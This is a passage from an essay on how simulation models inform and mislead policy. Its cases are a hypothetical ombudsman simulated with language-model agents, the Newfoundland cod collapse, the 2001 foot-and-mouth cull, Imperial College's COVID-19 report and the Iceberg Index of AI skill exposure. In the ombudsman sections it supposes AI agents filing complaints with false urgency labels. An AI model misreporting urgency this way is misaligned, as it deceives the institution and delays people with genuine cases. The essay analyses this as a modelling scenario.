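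Larooij and Törnberg, though critical, see a possible advantage in simulating with language, because people respond to stories and to what they think an institution stands for. If a newspaper calls the ombudsman a lottery, simulated customers who can read the article may change their behavior in ways no modeler thought to program. Older rule-based models aren't automatically safer, since a rule that 5% of unhappy customers complain may be just as arbitrary as a persona.

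This seems a good reason to use language models to look for possible failures, but a weaker reason to use them to explain failures. Larooij and Törnberg write that some older models earned trust by matching real data closely, and others, like Schelling's, by being so simple that anyone could see how they worked. Language-model simulations are hard to calibrate and too complicated to understand at a glance. Researchers could partly address this by using the language model to discover a reaction, then writing that reaction as a simple rule. If the rule produces the same failure, they can run it thousands of times to see why the failure happens.

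### Institutions that don't exist yet

No country has an ombudsman whose complaints come mostly from AI agents, so researchers have no data on one. For systems that nobody can observe, Sargent recommends exploring the simulation model's behavior as thoroughly as possible and comparing it with other models, though he adds that very high confidence is usually impossible. Validation is harder with language models because they can behave erratically in situations unlike those in their training data. A strange result may come from the new institution or from the language model's erratic behavior, and it can be hard to tell which.

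Dave and colleagues faced this problem with their simulated AI evaluators. They labeled each structural assumption as calibrated, anchored to outside evidence, or stipulated, so readers can see where the simulation is weakest. The weights that determine every benchmark score, for example, are stipulated. They also tested whether the simulation was necessary. A simple formula applied to the AI models' final abilities gave the right direction of change for all 13 benchmarks, but it gave the wrong direction for three when applied to the starting abilities. The result therefore depends on how the models developed during the run. Dave and colleagues still rank this evidence low in a hierarchy with prediction of new real-world data at the top.

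Researchers can also test the parts of a future institution that already exist. They could give current AI agents a set of old complaints and count how many the agents mark as urgent. They could offer some customers an agent and see who uses it. They could also ask the ombudsman's staff to sort a mixture of human and AI complaints. But the Prisoner's Dilemma results show that parts can behave differently once they interact.

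As AI use grows, researchers can test the simulation's intermediate predictions. Suppose it predicts that when agents file 10% of complaints, the share marked urgent will rise from 15% to 22%. If the share stays at 15%, the researchers should revise the model long before agents file most complaints. A correct prediction at 10% is less informative about what happens at 60%, because a queue can look stable until complaints exceed what staff can handle.

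### A checklist for the ombudsman

The table shows what the researchers would need for each of their three conclusions. Each column adds to the one before it.

| Test | Urgent cases could wait six months | False labels cause the delay | A deposit keeps waits under a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | It passes extreme cases, and no rule imposes the delay directly | Another team rebuilds it and gets the same result | Independent reviewers check it during development |
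| Inputs | Each value is possible, and so is the combination | Researchers have measured how often agents exaggerate urgency | Researchers have measured how customers respond to a deposit |
| Random seeds | The delay appears in some runs, and the researchers report how many | There are enough runs to compare true and false labels | About 300 runs without a long wait, to rule out a failure rate above 1% |
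| Prompts and models | The delay survives rewording and a change of language model | False labels lengthen waits in every model family tested | Waits stay under a month in every version tested |
| Other explanations | Not needed | The delay disappears with true labels, even if complaints stay numerous | The deposit still works if agents pay it automatically |
| Real data | Only enough to judge the inputs | A pattern that the rival explanations would not produce | A trial with real customers |

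Suppose agents file 60% of complaints in the simulation, and waits exceed six months in 12 of 30 runs with one language model and 9 of 30 with another. Rewording the prompts changes these numbers only slightly. If the program and inputs also pass their checks, the researchers can say that such delays could happen. That gives the ombudsman a good reason to start counting complaints from agents, which takes little effort.

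When the researchers make the labels truthful, the number of runs with long waits falls from 12 to 2 with the first language model, but only from 9 to 8 with the second, whose agents file many more complaints. The researchers can say that false labels may cause the delay, but not that they are the general cause, so an ombudsman who only checked labels could still face a backlog.

With the deposit, the wait never exceeds a month in any run. But nearly all the simulated customers respond to $20 the same way, whatever their income, so the runs provide no evidence about whether poorer people would stop complaining. The ombudsman could charge the deposit in a few randomly chosen regions, give some customers there an AI agent, and compare the waits and the number of justified complaints with those elsewhere. Until such a trial is done, the simulation is a reason to test the deposit, but not to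 charge it nationwide.

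## How policymakers have used and misused simulation results

Suppose the ombudsman's researchers publish their three conclusions. A newspaper reports that AI agents will make people with frozen accounts wait six months, although the researchers showed only that this could happen. The ombudsman charges the $20 deposit nationwide without first trying it on real customers, because waits stayed short in the simulation. A minister who already wanted a deposit announces that the simulation results make one necessary.

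The newspaper read an exploration as a forecast, the ombudsman acted on an untested forecast, and the minister used a model to avoid responsibility for a decision. These errors need different remedies. The ombudsman could not have learned from more careful reporting whether the deposit works, and the minister could still have used the result to avoid responsibility after a trial. Governments have made all three errors with models of fish, livestock disease and COVID-19.

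### The collapse of Newfoundland's cod

On July 2, 1992, Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, banned cod fishing off the northeast coast of Newfoundland and Labrador. According to Edmonds and ní Aodha, 30,000 people lost their jobs that day. During the 1980s, official models had shown the stock growing, and investment in the fishery continued. Inshore fishermen repeatedly disputed the figures. Several commissions looked into their concerns, but the same kind of model-based assessment reassured the commissioners. In 1989, the fisheries department revised its models and found that it had overestimated the stock by up to a factor of two.

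An invented example shows the damage such an error can do. Suppose a fishery has 1,000 units of fish, and whatever remains after each year's catch grows by 25%. A catch of 200 is sustainable, because the remaining 800 grow back to 1,000. If officials believe there are 2,000 units, they will set a quota of 400 by the same reasoning.

| | Stock with a quota of 200 | Stock with a quota of 400 |
|---|---|---|
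| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After one year | 1,000 | 750 |
| After two years | 1,000 | 438 |
| After three years | 1,000 | 47 |

Officials would have to notice the decline within a year or two, while their model still showed plenty of fish.

An independent panel under Leslie Harris reviewed the science in 1990. It described the scientists as "lulled by false data signals" and, to some extent, overconfident in their predictions. It also blamed weak peer review. In a sociological history of the assessments, Finlayson argued that scientists and officials were so committed to the idea of a recovering stock that they interpreted the models to fit it. If so, more data of the same kind would not have corrected the error quickly.

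The models were not the only cause. Other accounts emphasize overfishing, environmental changes or poor management, and even with accurate figures, the government might have set high quotas to protect jobs. But the overestimates made a lower quota much harder to justify. Officials also disregarded the fishermen's complaints, which were the closest thing to an independent test of the forecast.

### Ten pitfalls

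Edmonds and ní Aodha use the cod case to introduce ten pitfalls for people who apply agent-based models to policy.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Institutionalized assumptions | A field repeats an assumption until nobody checks it | Write down every assumption, even the obvious ones |
| Theoretical spectacles | Modelers notice only what fits their theory | Have independent people examine the assumptions |
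| Model spread | People take a model's popularity as proof of its quality | Assess familiar models again before reusing them |
| Confusion over purpose | People use a model for a job it was not built or tested for | Choose one purpose and keep to it |
| Unknown limits | A realistic appearance hides what the model leaves out | Explore the model widely and keep reviewing its parts |
| Downplayed uncertainty | Officials consider fewer options and later get surprises | State the uncertainty plainly |
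| False security | A forecast becomes a reason to do nothing | Don't oversell the model, and keep the caveats attached to its conclusions |
| Narrowed evidence | Numbers push out local and informal knowledge | Remember that a model can't hold everything people know |
| Facts in place of values | A political choice looks like a calculation | Ask which parts of the question concern values |
| Misunderstood policymaking | Modelers expect officials to move neatly from evidence to decision | Ask how officials are likely to use the model |

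Agent-based models make several of these pitfalls worse. They need many small assumptions, such as placing the agents on a flat map, and any of these may fail when the model is put to a new use, without anybody noticing. They also look realistic. Edmonds and ní Aodha cite research suggesting that undue confidence in a result can increase with distance from the people who produced it. An adviser who has read only a summary may therefore trust a simulation more than its programmer does.

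Most of the precautions are for modelers to take, which limits their effect. A modeler can attach a caveat to a result but can't make a minister repeat it. Edmonds and ní Aodha partly accept this, doubting that even a careful model would broaden the debate in a government that suppresses other views.

They also criticize a common picture of policymaking, which they find in the British government's *Magenta Book*, a guide to evaluation. In this picture, officials choose indicators of success, describe the options, predict the costs and benefits of each, and pick the best. This procedure fails if nobody can predict the costs and benefits. Officials under pressure to produce a prediction then have a reason to accept whatever one they can get.

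### The foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. When it reached Britain in February 2001, officials stopped livestock movements and began the traditional response of slaughtering infected animals and any that might have had contact with them. In March, on advice from epidemic modelers, the government also began killing the susceptible animals on every farm next to an infected one, a policy called the contiguous cull.

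The veterinary scientist Paul Kitching was among the harshest critics. *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, which he wrote with two colleagues, says "unvalidated predictive models" drove the policy and calls the episode a warning about models abused for "scientific opportunism". It reports that about ten million animals died and that the slaughter disgusted the public. That total covers the whole epidemic and its control, including the traditional slaughter, so it does not measure the harm done by the modelers' advice.

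Mansley and colleagues (2011) concluded in *Destructive Tension* that the movement ban and traditional slaughter had brought the spread under control seven days before the contiguous cull began. A separate cull of sheep within three kilometers of infected farms also started after the epidemic had peaked, and tests of the slaughtered sheep found infection in only one flock.

In *Nature* in 2001, the modelers Neil Ferguson, Christl Donnelly and Roy Anderson of Imperial College defended the policy, arguing that Britain could not have controlled the epidemic as well as it did without the additional culling. They thought that applying the most efficient measures earlier would have made the epidemic much smaller.

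The timing of the peak can't settle the argument by itself, because a cull can shorten an epidemic that is already shrinking. Suppose 100 farms are infected and each infects $R$ others on average, with $R$ below 1. The total number of infected farms, including the first 100, is

$$\frac{100}{1-R}$$

If traditional measures bring $R$ down to 0.9, 1,000 farms are infected in total. If culling neighbors lowers $R$ to 0.7, the total is 333, so the cull prevents 667 infections. But if the cull also requires slaughter on four uninfected farms for every infected one, another 1,332 farms lose their animals, bringing the total loss to 1,665 farms instead of 1,000. In this invented case, the cull reduces the epidemic, as the modelers say, but does more harm than good, as the critics say. A government needs to know both the effect on $R$ and how many healthy farms would lose their animals.

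*Accuracy of Models for the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Epidemic* (Tildesley et al., 2008) later compared a model's predictions with what happened on individual farms. The model correctly identified only 5–15% of the farms that reported infection. Two runs of the model agreed with each other about equally poorly, so chance alone could explain the low figure. The model predicted which farms officials would cull less well than expected, because it represented the human response less well than the disease.

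Tildesley and colleagues thought this type of model represented the epidemic reliably. Some of them had helped build one of the models that the government used, and they already had the 2001 data, so their test was easier than forecasting during the outbreak. Britain had not had a major foot-and-mouth epidemic since the late 1960s, and in March 2001 the modelers had only a few weeks of new data. The government was therefore acting on a forecast that nobody had properly tested. Waiting for a test was also risky, because an infected farm could infect others within days.

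### Imperial College's COVID-19 report

On March 16, 2020, Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College published a report on how to reduce deaths from COVID-19. They simulated individual people who could infect one another at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. Each of the report's figures for Britain depended on what people and the government did.

| Assumption | Simulated deaths in Britain |
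|---|---|
| No measures, and nobody changes their behavior | 510,000 |
| Sick people isolate, their households quarantine, and older people reduce contact | About 250,000 |
| These households also isolate, everyone reduces contact, and schools close whenever intensive-care cases rise | Under 50,000 over two years |

The report described the first scenario as unlikely and included it to show what the other policies could prevent. Yet its figures of 510,000 deaths in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States became the ones people remembered. On March 25, after Britain had locked down, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths might stay below 20,000. Some commentators treated this as a retraction of the 510,000, although the two figures assumed different policies. In the United States, President Trump said that holding deaths to between 100,000 and 200,000 would be a very good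 job. He was comparing those numbers with the 2.2 million, which assumed that nobody did anything, and almost any policy would look successful by that comparison.

Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, object that "510,000" also suggests too much precision. When the Imperial team varied the basic reproduction number from 2.0 to 2.6, the result ranged from 410,000 to 550,000. The basic reproduction number is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune.

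Later work suggests that this range was too narrow. In *Effect of School Closures on Mortality from Coronavirus Disease 2019*, Rice and colleagues (2020) reran the model and found that it would have forecast the first wave well with a reproduction number of about 3.5. This supports the model's structure, though they chose the value after seeing the data. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling and colleagues (2021) found that 19 of the model's 940 parameters affected the results most, and that the model could amplify uncertainty in these inputs up to threefold in its output. They also found that the model described later data poorly, and that varying the parameters did not capture the uncertainty in its structure.

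Britain never tried the policy behind the 510,000 figure, so none of this shows that the figure was wrong as a conditional result. The low figures are easier to compare with events. Britain recorded more than 150,000 deaths over the following two years, far more than in the strictest scenarios. But more infectious variants appeared, and the real measures started later and differed from the simulated ones, so the comparison tests the policy assumptions as well as the model.

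British ministers often said during the Covid-19 pandemic that they were "following the science". A simulation could estimate how many deaths a school closure might prevent, but ministers still had to decide how much lost schooling that was worth. Saltelli and colleagues write that politicians should not be able to shift accountability to models of their choice. The danger is greatest in an emergency, when ministers have to make unpopular decisions quickly and can cite a large number to justify them.

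### Five rules for using models

Saltelli and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, propose five rules. Their examples come from several fields:

1. **Mind the assumptions.** Vary everything uncertain at once, including the equations. Three members of the group did this with forecasts of how much farmland people will irrigate, and the estimates varied more than fivefold.
2. **Mind the hubris.** Adding detail can make predictions worse. A model of the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters. But the time that water would take to reach the waste was uncertain by a factor of about 1,000, so the rest of the detail hardly mattered.
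3. **Mind the framing.** A model reflects its builders' interests and values. The US Army Corps of Engineers used one called GENESIS to support the case for beach projects. It couldn't realistically predict erosion by waves, and people could easily manipulate it to make a project look worthwhile.
4. **Mind the consequences.** A precise number can push other considerations aside. The World Health Organization's prediction of up to 190,000 COVID-19 deaths in Africa came from raising ten uncertain probabilities by an arbitrary 10%.
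5. **Mind the unknowns.** Experts should say when they can't answer. Saltelli and colleagues praise the American epidemiologist Anthony Fauci for telling a politician that there was "no number-answer" to a question.

These rules are the considered opinion of experienced critics, who give examples of failures but no evidence that governments make better decisions when they follow the rules. Some of the advice can also conflict. Varying every uncertain assumption may produce a range so wide that an official ignores it and picks a convenient number. Exploratory modelers can reduce that risk by also reporting which conditions separate good outcomes from bad ones, as in the retraining example.

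The Imperial report varied one input over a range that probably left out the best value, so the rule about assumptions would have applied to it. The rule about hubris applies to the Iceberg Index, which comes with a model of 151 million workers.

### What the Iceberg Index measures

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the American workforce's skills AI tools can technically perform. It represents 151 million workers in 923 occupations and about 3,000 counties, and compares their skills with what more than 13,000 AI tools can do. A language model helped match the tools to the skills, and people reviewed the matches.

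For each occupation, the Index weights every skill by how important it is, how common it is, and whether AI can perform it. A skill counts as automatable if tools exist that a language model could use for relevant tasks. For technology occupations alone, where AI use is most visible, the result is 2.2% of total wage value, or about $211 billion. Including administrative, financial and professional work raises it to 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion.

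The Iceberg Index measures the share of wages tied to skills that AI tools overlap with, not the share of jobs that will be lost. Suppose an office employs 100 clerks at $50,000 each, and AI tools overlap with skills that account for 12% of their wages, or $600,000. The office might cut 12 jobs, keep everyone and give each clerk almost five hours a week for other work, or leave the tools alone because they make too many mistakes. The Index is 12% in all three cases. MIT's *The Iceberg Index: Frequently Asked Questions* makes the same distinction, and adds that the Index does not model economic incentives or employers' decisions to adopt AI.

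Chopra and colleagues say the Index does not predict job losses, adoption dates or net employment effects. They compare it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows exposure but not when an earthquake will happen. They also leave the results of simulating AI adoption to later work. The 11.7% therefore comes from matching and weighting skills, not from simulating workers as they lose jobs, retrain or compete with one another.

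### How well the Index was tested

Chopra and colleagues report two tests. In the first, occupations with similar skills in their framework matched 85% of the job changes that workers commonly make. This supports their description of occupations, but both the skills and the job-change data come from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, so the test is less independent than it sounds. It also provides little evidence about which tasks AI can do, because a framework that accurately measured how similar accountants and auditors are would pass even if its list of AI tools were badly wrong.

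The second test compared states' exposure in technology occupations with their use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Chopra and colleagues sorted the states into three roughly equal groups by each measure, and 69% of states fell into the same group both times. Random sorting would put about a third of states in the same group, so the two measures are related. But the test covers only the 2.2% figure, and nobody has compared the much larger 11.7% figure with AI use in the same way.

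In 18% of states, exposure was higher than AI use would suggest, and in 13% it was lower. Chopra and colleagues take this difference as support for calling the Index a leading indicator, but it is weak evidence because it amounts to only two or three states. To show that exposure comes before adoption, they would also need to follow the states over time.

They cite the model's earlier use in epidemics as further support. Saltelli and colleagues argue that modelers must validate a model again for each new application, so they would not accept this. A model that works for epidemics may not work for software adoption, because employers decide whether to buy software, while people don't choose to catch a virus.

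It is unclear whether the Index's result is too high or too low. Chopra and colleagues call it an upper bound because they assume that a skill AI has shown in one occupation transfers to others. Elsewhere, they call it conservative because it counts only tools already in production. Both effects may be real, but nobody knows which is larger. The Index also leaves out robots, and its catalog dates from 2025, before the large improvements in AI agents during 2026.

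### How the press reported it

The CBS News headline *AI can already do the work of 12% of America's workforce* presents the result as a share of workers. Gizmodo's *MIT Report Claims 11.7% of U.S. Labor Can Be Replaced* goes further and attributes the claim about replacement to the researchers. Smith (2025) also wrote in the headline of Fortune's *MIT report* that AI can "replace nearly 12%" of the workforce.

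Smith's article cautions that the figure doesn't predict when jobs will disappear, but it also says that the study counts work AI can do at a competitive cost. Neither the paper nor MIT's answers to common questions supports the claim about cost. That claim changes the meaning of the result, because an employer has much more reason to replace a worker with a tool that saves money than with one that merely works. Fortune discloses that generative AI helped with the first draft and that an editor checked it, but this doesn't show where the mistake came from.

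The Iceberg paper contains no simulated scenario of job losses. But CBS News also reports that the Index "simulated" how workers interact and overlap with AI, and a reader could easily conclude that a supercomputer had simulated the future labor market and found 12% of workers replaceable. The Imperial report, by contrast, did contain the scenario that people mistook for a forecast.

The researchers made the misunderstanding more likely. They write in their abstract that the project simulates the labor market and lets policymakers test interventions before spending billions. Their disclaimer is clear and they repeat it, but they also describe states as vulnerable and warn of an "automation surprise". Journalists under time pressure will probably use the number and the dramatic phrase.

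### Tennessee's plan

Tennessee released its AI Advisory Council's first action plan on November 24, 2025. *Tennessee Sets Bold Course for AI Leadership* (State of Tennessee, 2025) presents the plan as a roadmap for using AI responsibly in government, education and industry. The plan recommends using models of this kind to monitor AI's effects on the workforce. This is a modest use, since the plan doesn't treat 11.7% as a forecast of unemployment or make spending depend on it.

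MIT Media Lab's *The Labor Market has an Iceberg Problem* (2026) says that Tennessee "formally adopted" the Index in a 2026 action plan as the framework for monitoring AI's impact on workers. Unless the state has issued another plan, this overstates what it decided. The article also says that the Index measures how exposure compounds across workers, firms and regions, a kind of result that the 2025 paper had left to future simulations.

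Some of the people who developed the Index also work in or advise state government. They include DeAndrea Salvador of the North Carolina General Assembly, two staff members of Utah's Office of AI Policy, and Prasanna Balaprakash of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who sat on Tennessee's council. The agenda for the council's November 17 meeting, when it was scheduled to vote on the plan, lists Balaprakash as one of seven external members (Tennessee Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council, 2025).

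The agenda doesn't show how Balaprakash voted or who proposed using such models, and there is no evidence of anything improper. Officials who help build a model can explain what they need from it, and a council on AI naturally wants experts. But because people connected with Tennessee helped create the Index, the state's interest in it is not independent evidence of its quality. Tennessee could have asked an economist who had no part in the project to review the recommendation.

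The Index also can't measure AI's impact. Exposure rises when developers release a new bookkeeping tool, even if no firm in Tennessee buys it, and may not change if firms stop hiring bookkeepers. The state needs data on hiring, wages and hours to measure impact, but the Index could help it decide where to look first. Tennessee scores 1.3% for technology work but 11.6% overall, largely because of administrative and coordinating jobs in factories and supply chains. Officials could follow hiring for those jobs in payroll records and compare it with hiring for less exposed jobs nearby.

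Policymakers should be more careful about comparing Tennessee with other states. The paper gives no margin of error for the state figures, and many are close together. It puts Ohio at 11.8% in one passage and 11.34% in another, a discrepancy larger than the gap between Tennessee and the national average.

There is little public evidence of what states did with the Index during 2026. MIT Media Lab's *Project Iceberg receives AI for Economic Opportunity grant from GitLab Foundation* says several states now use it to monitor disruption, but doesn't name them or describe a decision the Index changed. The $250,000 grant will pay for figures by ZIP code, regular updates and tools for simulating policies. The finer figures will be useful only if the matches between skills and tools are reliable, because any error in the matches will be repeated in every ZIP code with the same mix of occupations.

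### Examples of better use

Weather forecasting is Saltelli and colleagues' main example of modelling that serves society well. Forecasters have tested their models against millions of outcomes, and users learn from experience how far to trust them. The people who bear the risk can use the forecast to make their own decisions. Given a 30% chance of a storm, one fisherman might sail while another with a smaller boat stays in port.

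AI policy offers few chances to learn this way, because a state won't experience thousands of transitions to AI workers. Saltelli and colleagues' other examples, flood risk and some fisheries management, are therefore closer to AI policy. In those cases, modelers asked the people affected about the inputs and the goals. For a labor-market model, dispatchers could say which jobs they would accept after a layoff, and employers what would make them trust an AI system. A dispatcher may point out at once that a supposedly suitable job requires night shifts. But people may predict their own behavior badly, so modelers would still need to check the answers against data.

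A simulation is also easier to use well when someone has named the decision it should inform, as NASDAQ did with smaller price increments and the Bank of England does with limits on mortgage lending.

### Safeguards for each failure

| Case | Main error | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland cod | Acting on an untested forecast | Compare the estimates with inshore catches every year, and lower the quota while they disagree |
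| Foot-and-mouth cull | Acting on a poorly tested forecast | Test models before an outbreak, then update the policy as new cases arrive |
| Imperial's COVID-19 report | Reading a scenario as a forecast and leaving value judgments to "the science" | Print the assumptions beside every number, and have ministers explain the trade-offs |
| Iceberg Index | Reading exposure as possible job losses | Put "share of wage value, not jobs" in the title or first sentence |

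These safeguards can lead to unnecessary quota cuts, since fishermen may complain for reasons unrelated to the stock, and a cut takes away income that some families can't spare. But an unnecessary cut does less harm than failing to make a needed one. In the earlier example, a quota of 200 instead of 400 for a year would save the fishery if the stock was really 1,000, and would leave most of the uncaught fish available later if it was 2,000. Canada could also have paid fishermen during a temporary cut, so that they weren't the only ones bearing the cost of checking the estimate.

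Time was short during the foot-and-mouth epidemic, but modelers could have prepared between outbreaks by fitting their models to earlier epidemics and asking veterinarians to look for unrealistic assumptions. The government could also have set a date to review the contiguous cull and published the conditions for ending it, such as a rate of spread that was already low enough under traditional measures. In the invented example, officials who knew that $R$ had fallen to 0.9 would at least have asked how many healthy farms they would have to cull to reduce it further.

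Clearer labels would have prevented some of the confusion about simulated COVID-19 deaths and the Iceberg Index. A table that puts the assumed policy before the number is harder to misquote. It won't stop a journalist or politician who wants the largest number, so modelers also need to correct prominent errors in public. Their institutions should hold publicity to the same standard as the paper, because a press office that calls an exposure measure an early warning of job disruption misleads readers even if the paper explains its limitations carefully.

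Better modeling can't prevent officials from shifting responsibility, but a legislature or auditor could ask the minister, before the results arrive, what finding would change the decision, and publish the answer. If the minister who wants a complaint deposit says that nothing would, the legislature would know that the simulation isn't the reason for the policy. It could then ask the minister who would pay the deposit and who might stop complaining.
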